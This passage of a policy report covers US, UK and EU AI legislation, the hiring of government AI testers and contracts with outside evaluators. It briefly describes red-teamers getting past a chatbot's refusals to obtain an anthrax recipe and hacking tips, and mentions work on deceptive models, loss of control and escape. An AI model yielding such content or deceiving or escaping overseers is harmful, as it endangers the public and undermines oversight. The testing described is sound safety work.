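The draft drew opposition from those who wanted less regulation and those who wanted more. Some companies objected to it, and the House Democrats' commission on AI said that it "does not meet the enormity" of the challenge, as quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verifiers and takes no money from AI developers, supported the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July.

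Splitting the draft let the easiest part move first. The Science Committee oversees NIST, so it could vote on the centre bill alone. Duties on companies fall mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House sent the FRONTIER Act to both committees. Obernolte and Trahan are prominent members of an Energy and Commerce subcommittee but do not lead it, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes, so they could not schedule a vote. Subramanyam pressed for a committee session in September. On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral in July.

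Eleven other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any that passed the House would also have needed Senate approval. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development, but warned that regulation might take a while.

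Cost was a smaller obstacle, partly because the sponsors kept the FRONTIER Act cheap. It authorises no money for the new Under Secretary. Registration fees would cover only the cost of registration, and developers would pay their own auditors and verifiers. But the Under Secretary's office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would then have to license verifiers and read every incident report. Without an appropriation, it could be as short of staff as New York's office, which hired its first full-time employee four months before the state's law takes effect.

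The White House preferred agreements with companies and had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on them, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The executive order that Trump signed two days before the House draft appeared rules out a licence for releasing models. His officials could argue that voluntary testing began within months, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would not have to start work until a year after the first licence. The sponsors could answer that a company can leave a voluntary scheme and the next president can end it.

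### After the midterm elections

Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills not passed by 3 January will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the centre bill and the AI Risk Evaluation Act would have to reintroduce them.

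A Democratic House may not favour the bipartisan bills. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats, but so are the members of the commission that found the draft inadequate. Democrats will now decide which bills get a vote, and they will probably demand more in exchange for preemption, such as an end date or a public testing programme. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill still needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

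The centre bill is the most likely to be reintroduced with few changes. It passed its committee with no votes against, and Republicans and Democrats objected to its budget mainly because they thought it was too low. But legal status alone would not require any developer to give the centre a model.

The new majority's committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's approval. Khanna did not have that power in August, when he asked Lutnick why the centre had lost two directors and stopped most of its public reports.

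## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

A law or a subpoena can get a government access to a model or a company's test records, but the government also needs staff who can run tests and understand the results. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at the British institute trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Such a test requires people who can write the algorithm and people who know enough biology to judge whether the recipe would work.

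According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the American centre divides this work among six teams, which cover the security of AI agents, AI in real workplaces, chemistry and biology, hacking, the assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. The frontier team builds software to run large numbers of tests quickly and looks for ways to measure partial progress on tasks that no model can finish. Other staff have to read what the models did, because scores may not show faults in a test. In the international tests of 2025, a wrong file name ruined four of ten attempts at one hacking challenge.

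Governments also have to hire technical staff before they need them. The British institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but recruiting a single specialist can take a government months.

| | EU AI Office | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | More than 140 in 2026 | About 250 in August 2025 | About 60 in early 2026 |
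| Specialists | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit | More than 100 technical staff | No separate figure |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 adverts | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | Ordinary federal scales stop just below $200,000 |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Almost any nationality, for technical posts | US citizens |
| Recruitment | About 40 more posts expected in 2027 | No technical vacancies listed on a 2026 careers page | No team hiring on 30 September 2026 |

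The American headcount is the Japanese institute's estimate. The institute also estimated that the EU's AI Office had about 60 people, but it may have left out staff who do not supervise AI companies.

### What the companies pay

Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British maximum is less than $200,000, and the highest salary in the AI Office's adverts is about $125,000. Much of a company package is usually paid in shares, whose value can fall but has more often risen in recent years. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

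The pay gap between London and Brussels is smaller after tax. Someone earning £145,000 in Britain keeps about £89,000 (roughly $119,000) after income tax and National Insurance, before any pension contributions. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, and the EU's own tax is light, so an employee on $120,000 in Brussels might take home only moderately less than the best-paid British researcher. Pay alone probably does not explain why the British institute hired so much faster.

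In Washington, the budget may limit hiring more than the pay scale does. The centre's $10 million a year is about $167,000 for each of 60 employees, and it must also cover computing, travel and office costs. Even if the budget is $15 million, as Representative Trahan's office says, the figure is only $250,000. Frontier researchers are used to large amounts of computing power, and a government that cannot provide it will find them harder to attract. The British institute advertises "ample compute" and early access to models alongside its holidays and pension.

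### Months of waiting, and the wrong passport

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates for the AI Office can wait several months for a decision, and that some have taken other jobs while waiting. All staff must be EU citizens. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is a political preference and not a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface said that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many in it move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

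Britain can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that attacks AI safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Security clearance limits what some foreign recruits can do. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every role requires vetting, so a researcher who arrives from Canada might be able to start testing a commercial model immediately, but might wait two years before working on a project that uses secret material.

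An agency whose work is mostly classified has less room to do this. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the backlog at one of the three agencies behind the classified American tests for frontier models. CISA was trying to rebuild after cuts the year before and was putting operational teams and regional staff first. Few if any of the 250 may be AI specialists, but an AI specialist who needs a clearance could face the same queue.

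### How many people work on AI safety in Brussels?

Reports on the AI Office's staffing give different totals, mostly because they count different units. Between the launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the start of the Office's enforcement powers in August, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, more than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity.

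On 28 July, Stan (2026) gave a lower figure for the same unit, 36 people, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. At the end of that week, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people together. If Stan's figure is right, the compliance unit had 35. About half of the Office therefore works on other subjects, such as promoting AI and international cooperation. A few departures, vacancies or temporary staff could explain the gap between 36 and "over 40" in the safety unit, and by late September, as Uuk noted, the New York Times was again reporting about 40.

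The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Several months into 2026, Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140". Either the Office had not filled all the posts or some staff had left.

Reports of the EU AI Office's plans for further growth may count some of the same jobs twice. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, wrote on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract jobs in the safety and compliance units and expected about 40 posts to open there during 2027. The 38 and the 40 are probably the same jobs, in which case most of the new monitors had not arrived when enforcement began. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support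 centralized operations* gives a figure of 53, which may overlap with the 40. Those 53 staff would help the Office centralise enforcement and run a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision.

The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) compares that request with the 36 officials in the safety unit, which implies that the team should more than quadruple. The comparison leaves out the compliance unit, which also supervises developers. If its staff are counted, the Commission's plans would bring the total to about 111, about 50 short of 160. Axel Voss already wanted at least 200 people in the two units in December 2024.

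Contract posts are quicker to create than permanent ones, but contract staff in a Commission department can normally stay for no more than six years. An engineer who joins in 2027 and becomes good at reading developers' safety reports would have to find another kind of post by 2033 or leave.

### Washington after the cuts of 2025

On 19 February 2025 Axios reported that everyone at NIST who was still on probation expected to lose their job, and that the AI Safety Institute would be "gutted". The cuts might reach 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%, according to Fortune (2025). The institute was much more exposed than the rest of the agency because it was only 15 months old and federal probation usually lasts at least a year, so anyone it had hired recently was at risk. An essay in Lawfare argued that firing these experts would undermine Trump's own aim of keeping the United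 States ahead in AI.

It is unclear how many of the institute's own staff lost their jobs. Fortune called the institute "effectively done for", but seven months later the renamed centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. The threat of job losses may still have done lasting damage. Researchers who choose public service over a company accept lower pay partly in return for useful and fairly secure work, and the events of 2025 made the work look much less secure.

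NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* later invited AI experts to join the centre as federal employees or guest researchers. By 30 September 2026, none of the centre's six teams was hiring. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) mentions further departures. The three senior officials who, according to Reuters, were due to move to the White House would make up 5% of a staff of 60.

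American agencies have ways round the ordinary hiring process. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, allowed agencies to recruit AI specialists directly, without the usual rating and ranking of applicants. Direct recruitment saves time but does not raise salaries. The House bill that would write the centre into law has a separate category of "critical technical experts" and limits how many the centre could employ, according to Roll Call.

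A cap is reasonable if Congress fears that managers will use special posts to avoid normal hiring rules. But this centre would probably run out of money before it reached the cap. If each expert cost $250,000 a year with benefits and equipment, 40 of them would use up the current budget. With the $100 million that Obernolte briefly proposed, the cap could become the main obstacle, so it made sense for him to offer amendments on both the budget and the cap.

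### What has worked

Britain has the best record so far. The government had one full-time frontier AI researcher in June 2023 and a technical staff of about 90 by August 2025. The AI Security Institute now counts more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reports "roughly 100 employees", which fits the technical staff but not the whole institute. The technical staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

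The institute pays technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which lets managers pay a young engineer well without promoting them to a senior grade. The allowance is worth slightly less than ordinary salary because the government's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base alone. On a £145,000 package with a £65,000 base, for example, the government would contribute about £18,800, compared with £42,000 if the whole package counted.

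Freedom from ordinary government procedure also helped. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, told Transformer that the government had deliberately spared it much of the usual bureaucracy. Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government decreased over time, because teams that get results with unusual freedom tend to be given more freedom. If he is right, a new body needs its exemptions most at the start, when it has no results to justify them.

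The work itself attracts people too. Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because coordination on AI was important and neglected. When he left the institute in 2026, he named its access to senior decision-makers and the unusually direct path from research to policy among its attractions. The New York Times reports that many of his colleagues turned down packages worth millions for what some call a government "tour of duty". People willing to do this are probably unusual, and there may not be enough of them for every country that wants a testing team.

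There is less evidence about secondments and fellowships. The British institute takes people on loan from other employers. One team at the American centre takes researchers through a National Academies fellowship programme, which has two application rounds a year and remained open when the team had no vacancies. Such schemes suit a defined research project but are less useful for a test that must be repeated in the same way for years, unless permanent staff keep the method and the records.

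Britain used nearly all of these methods at once, so the comparison with Brussels cannot show which mattered most. Britain also started with more money, £100 million against €46.5 million for the AI Office. Despite its handicaps, Brussels has hired good people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. These hires show that a legal mandate can also attract specialists, and that the Office's slow procedures and nationality rules may hurt recruitment more than its salaries do.

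### Keeping them

Staff who join government for a tour of duty eventually leave. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the British institute's founding members, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving left after about two years, for family reasons, and started a nonprofit research group in California. The institute's careers page lists the computer scientist Yarin Gal as a former research director. Three departures do not prove that the institute has a retention problem, but if technical staff stayed for two years on average, a team of 100 would have to recruit about 50 people a year to stay the same size.

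When someone who ran a test leaves, the institute loses a staff member and some of the knowledge needed to repeat the test in the same way. Its shared testing software holds only part of that knowledge.

Governments also recruit from one another. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025, while Grosse-Holz moved in the opposite direction. Such moves spread experience without adding to the total. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, Poland's government argued for creating a single AI regulator on the grounds that specialists are scarce, and that separate teams in every regulator would be wastefully expensive and would compete with one another.

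### The revolving door

Most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at a frontier developer or hope to work at one. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, led a governance team at OpenAI and became the Prime Minister's AI adviser while at the institute. Someone with her background knows what records a company keeps and which of its answers to question. But a tester might go easy on a former employer, or on a company that could later offer ten times the salary. Staff who leave may take knowledge of one developer's unreleased safeguards to a competitor.

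Shares create the clearest conflict of interest, and selling them can be expensive. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the British institute. The company's value has risen from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion. At that value, an investor who sold $10,000 of shares at the earlier value would have given up more than $2 million, ignoring dilution from later share issues. Hogarth told the New York Times that "it wasn't a trivial decision at all", but that he believed government had a role to play.

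US federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that directly affect their own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A government engineer who owns OpenAI shares would therefore normally have to sell them or stay out of tests of OpenAI's models, and perhaps of its rivals' models too. On a small team, staying out could mean losing the person best able to do the tests. Selling may also be difficult, because employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale.

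Divestment removes the conflict of interest created by staff's existing holdings, but not the one created by the prospect of a job at a company they test. British civil servants may need permission for outside work for up to two years after they leave, which can delay a move to a company they dealt with. A strict ban on such moves would be safer, but it would make a two-year tour of duty much less attractive to someone who expects to return to industry. Rotating testers between companies and having a second team check important findings would deter fewer recruits. Publishing results would also help, because outsiders could notice if one developer always did suspiciously well.

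Defenders of the revolving door can point out that the British institute does not license models, so its staff cannot reward a company with permission to sell. The institute has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including models from its staff's former employers. This is reassuring, but testers without such ties might have found more. The AI Office needs stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest because its findings can lead to fines.

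Some of the influence is not financial. Irving says that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed it on habits of thought he had brought with him. He writes that work needing full access to the most advanced models is still easier inside a company, but that safety teams there tend to pursue a narrow range of ideas. A government team made up only of their former colleagues might overlook the same risks. Recruiting from intelligence agencies and universities, as Britain has done, is a partial remedy.

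Another danger is that governments will treat industry experience as disloyalty. This may have happened to Collin Burns, who was director of the American centre for four days. Unnamed sources claimed that the White House removed him because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to Mitchell. Scientific experience without the same tie to a frontier developer is a sensible background for a director, but a ban on hiring any staff from the leading developers would exclude many of the few specialists who already know how to do the job.

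## Monitoring work left to nonprofits and contractors

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can pay other organisations to do the monitoring, or read what they publish. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed a hybrid model in which universities and contractors would do part of the work, but the main datasets and tools would stay in government. Since then, nonprofits have built several of the best-known measurements, and governments have become their customers.

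### Who measures what

| Task | Who does much of it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating training compute and data-centre capacity | Epoch AI | Mostly one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving |
| Tracking capabilities over time | METR (length of tasks that AI agents can complete), Epoch AI (benchmark scores) | Mostly donors |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Apollo Research (deception), SecureBio (biology), FAR.AI (attacks on safeguards) | Donors, governments, an industry-backed fund and, in Apollo's case, commercial customers |
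| Recording incidents | The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative | Donors, with help from volunteers |

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, five times the threshold in the old federal reporting rules. xAI released the model in July 2025, six months after those rules ended, so the best public figure came from a nonprofit. Epoch AI also estimated that a data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had as much computing power as 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By its count, five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Officials could use these estimates as a starting point for working out where the next frontier model might come from.

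METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its *Why donate?* describes a pilot, the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR assessed the danger from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part.

Apollo Research has become more commercial. In 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major developers, and it has since become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It now sells Watcher, a tool that other companies use to monitor AI coding agents.

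Incident databases are the weakest of these sources for early warning because they rely mainly on press reports. A database could not have recorded the activity of OpenAI's agents on RubyGems in May 2026 until researchers made it public in September.

### The AI Office's €9 million tender

The EU's AI Office has made the most systematic use of outside evaluators. In early May 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth about €9 million for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. Bids were due by 25 August, and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

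The Commission divided the work into six contracts, called lots. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, listed the sums:

| Lot | Subject | Budget | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyberattack | €2 million | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR and Epoch AI, judging by the subject of their contracts |
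| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
| 5 | Effects on society, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The first five lots have much the same tasks, which the Commission set out in the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*:

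1. Hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm, and set thresholds for how much risk is too much.
2. Build new tests that only the Commission will have, and fit existing public tests into the same scheme.
3. Write a standard procedure for running the tests and a template for reporting the results.
4. Carry out harder evaluations on request. One kind is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI.
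5. Brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods.

The sixth lot supplies the software and cloud computing for testing agents. The scheme covers most of the steps from indicator to warning, and the regular briefings are monitoring in the strict sense.

The first lot's consortium has three members with different specialities, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI attacks models to find weaknesses, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI models risks. GovAI and two companies, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp, are subcontractors. SecureBio will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test and measure how well human experts do on its tests (SecureBio, 2026). Without the experts' scores, the Office could learn that a model answered 40% of the questions correctly but not whether a trained virologist would do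 better.

In July 2025 SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained that standard consultancies usually won AI tenders because they knew the paperwork, although most had no idea about the subject. This time specialists won at least part of the work. A consultancy, Technopolis Group, leads the work on society, but its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) notes that the company had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice.

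The tender also let the Office use American contractors, although it can employ only EU citizens. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that the Commission hired METR, which is based in Berkeley, California, and EquiStamp, another American organisation. According to SamuelK, non-EU bidders had to meet eligibility rules that depended on their country, but subcontractors did not.

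€9.08 million over three years is a modest sum, about €3 million a year, or enough for roughly 20 specialists at a full cost of €150,000 each. The contractors will also help to set thresholds, which is partly a political choice. Virologists can estimate how much easier a model makes it to grow a virus, but officials should decide how much easier is acceptable. A small staff may find it hard to challenge a threshold that its contractors recommend.

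### What Britain buys and funds

The British institute has about 250 staff but still buys a lot of outside work. On 1 July 2025 it signed a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research nonprofit, for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomous behaviour. The contract notice, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million. Eighteen organisations bid through a government purchasing scheme for AI services. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%.

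The institute has bought other outside work. DSIT (2025) listed a contract on the government's procurement website worth up to £5.3 million for less than six months of research from October 2024. Stotles' *AI Safety Institute* describes automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge that the institute commissioned. The institute also paid SaferAI about £64,000 to review how it assesses risk, according to DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*.

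Britain also uses a contractor for the expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), the government awarded £720,000 to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, to deliver the 2025/2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The government had awarded an earlier contract without competition in 2024 because it judged that only Mila could do the work, according to a notice on Find a Tender. That judgement may well have been right, but a buyer with one possible supplier has little power to demand changes.

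Grants give the institute less control over the results than contracts do, but they increase the supply of methods and people. The institute's largest programme, the Alignment Project, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The grants average about £450,000 each and fund research on making AI do what people intend, which is only indirectly useful for monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as funders, though company money does less harm here than it would in a programme to test those companies' models.

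### America's consortium, and panels of experts

The US centre had less money and brought in outsiders mainly through a consortium, which NIST launched in February 2024. According to AI CERTs, more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups joined to develop tests together. METR is a member. The consortium outlasted the change of administration, at least in some form. In a February 2026 update to *BABL AI Lauds Launch of US AI Safety Institute Consortium* (Werner, 2024), BABL AI, an auditing firm and member, described the consortium's research as expanding.

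A consortium is a good place to work on shared methods, which benefits from many points of view, but it is badly suited to judging a particular model because its members include developers.

The US institute also named Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to developers, as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement in which the government would help create tests for independent organisations to run. In June 2025 Meta, an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale AI, which had been independent of developers when the government chose it.

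After the institute became CAISI, it gave SecureBio an award to develop biological tests. SecureBio calls its later work for the AI Office its second major government contract of this kind.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's research service, the JRC, ran a pool of specialists from around the world, who wrote six reports on subjects such as training compute thresholds. According to JRC (2025), their work informed the Commission's guidelines on which developers the AI Act covers. The arrangement worked because the question could be settled in a fixed period, but a pool that disbands after ten months cannot follow how models change.

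Much of the remaining contact is informal. Apollo Research has briefed the AI Office and the US centre on deceptive models and shown officials private demonstrations, according to its *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts*. Such briefings require little of governments, but Apollo chooses what to demonstrate, and officials don't have to act on what they learn.

### The case for using outsiders

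The best reason for governments to leave monitoring work to nonprofits and contractors is their expertise. SecureBio already has a virology test, so it would make little sense for the EU, Britain and the United States each to build their own. Small teams can also bring in rare specialists for a few weeks without creating permanent jobs for them.

The evidence that contracting is faster than hiring is more mixed. The AI Office opened its tender in May 2025, and the project on social effects started eight months later, in January 2026. The Office can take about that long to hire a few people. But the contracts brought in several teams that already had working tests and software, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August.

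Outside bodies can also be harder for a new government to silence. An administration can stop the US centre's reports, but it has no such authority over METR or Epoch AI. This protection is strongest for organisations funded by donations, because a government can end its contract with a contractor that depends on it.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant received from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is more than twice the fiscal 2026 appropriation for the US government's testing centre, although the grant may have to last several years.

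### Who pays the evaluators?

Epoch AI depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which provided about 96% of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch discloses amounts. Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving has tried to influence Epoch's findings, but if it changed its priorities, governments could lose one of their best sources on computing power and would have no say in the decision.

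Money from AI companies creates a more direct conflict of interest. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all been clients or partners of Epoch AI, which also holds semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. In January 2025 critics complained that Epoch AI had been slow to disclose OpenAI's support for FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test that OpenAI used to demonstrate a new model (Eulerpool, *Transparency in AI Research*, 2025). Epoch AI now lists these relationships publicly and asks for editorial control over what it publishes. Readers can therefore take the relationships into account when judging a result, which they could not do when FrontierMath appeared.

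METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing this free access and its openness to donations from some developers' employees. METR has since barred such donations. Free access is harder to give up because buying it could be very expensive for a nonprofit.

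Industry money has also reached the EU's contractors. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the leading developers, has supported research through the AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights among the recipients, and all three now work on the EU's weapons lot. The fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

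This matters more for a contractor's judgement than for a fixed set of questions. The Commission can rerun the virology test, compare it with private tests and ask other experts to check the answers. It would find it much harder to detect that a contractor had been slightly too generous in judging whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

### Access, continuity and secrets

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to look inside the company, and OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) points out that under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the riskiest models should give outside evaluators free access for testing. But Meta has not signed the Code.

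A nonprofit can also stop monitoring. Apollo Research can move more of its staff to Watcher if that earns more than evaluations do, and Epoch AI can drop a dataset that no donor wants to fund. A contract prevents this only while it lasts. Technopolis Group's project runs until the end of 2028, after which the Commission will have to find new money or take over the work.

By then the contractors' staff may know more about the tests than the officials who own them. The tender reduces this risk by requiring written procedures and tests that are part of the Commission's own toolkit. Officials would have to run some of the tests alongside the contractors to gain the practical knowledge that written procedures leave out.

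Several organisations also appear more than once. FAR.AI works on two of the EU lots, and EquiStamp is a subcontractor on one and has worked on loss of control. SaferAI has worked for both the EU and the UK government, and SecureBio for both the EU and the US government. Two governments may therefore reach the same conclusion because they bought the same test.

The strictest limit on monitoring by outside groups is their lack of access to classified information. Staff without security clearances cannot see the secret American cyber tests or the threat intelligence behind them. A nonprofit can find that a model is good at exploiting software flaws, but it probably cannot learn that a foreign intelligence service is already using the same technique.

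### When the official reports stopped

The US centre's silence from June 2026 was a test of whether outside bodies could replace it, and they kept publishing. Epoch AI published its review of Mythos Preview that month. METR and Redwood later investigated OpenAI's agents, and METR's work also led Anthropic to a security incident it had missed. Apollo Research published work on an OpenAI coding product in October and on developers' internal use of AI in November.

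The centre still published some findings on Chinese models, but the most important gap was in its public findings on unreleased American models. Outsiders could not fill that gap because they can test those models only if the developer lets them. Epoch AI's review used public evidence, and such reviews become less informative when governments and companies publish less.

Governments relied on outsiders to different degrees. In the EU, the JRC's experts influenced the official guidelines, and contractors are building much of the Office's testing method. By early December, however, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, so there was no known enforcement decision based on the contractors' tests. The UK government used outside research to support a large in-house team that ran its best-known tests. The US government bought some biological testing, but its new process for frontier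 models runs through security agencies. The evidence suggests that outside work adds most where officials have enough staff to use it.

### Proposals to make evaluators independent

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose the most complete remedy in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026. They argue that AI safety claims "rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". They overlook the tests by the British and American governments, but they describe most private evaluation fairly.

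A proposed federal clearinghouse would oversee the firms that audit AI developers and accredit auditors that met minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to support the system, which would give new auditors a steadier income. The clearinghouse would act as a neutral intermediary and assign an auditor to each audit.

The last step is the most valuable because an auditor that a developer can replace has a reason to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose their own verifiers. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare their system with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the auditors. Their system goes further, because a public company still picks its audit firm.

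The opt-in fee is the weak point because developers could leave if they disliked their auditors. If five developers each paid $5 million a year, the departure of two would cut the clearinghouse's income from $25 million to $15 million. Developers would also have less reason to join the more they had to hide. A compulsory fee would fix this but would need a law with stronger support in Congress.

Political independence is also uncertain. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the neutrality and expertise of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse would be federal too. An administration that wanted gentler audits could pressure the officials who accredit and assign the auditors. Giving those officials fixed terms might not help much if the president could still remove them. Publishing the accreditation standards and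 assigning auditors at random from a qualified list would leave less room for interference.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would accept only assessors with a record of testing models and good internal security, and would approve their methods. Neither individual developers nor the White House would control the money. However, industry would help write the criteria, and companies could still stop contributing.

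Fathom prefers a market in which customers and companies that use AI, as well as developers, would pay for trusted assessments. It presented the idea to congressional staff and federal agencies in December 2025, according to its *Congressional Briefing*. A hospital buying an AI system might well pay for a demanding test, because it would suffer if the system failed. The hospital would have much less reason to pay to test whether an unreleased model could escape from its developer, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Governments would still have to fund that kind of test, and either give outside evaluators clearance to see secret material or employ enough testers of their own.
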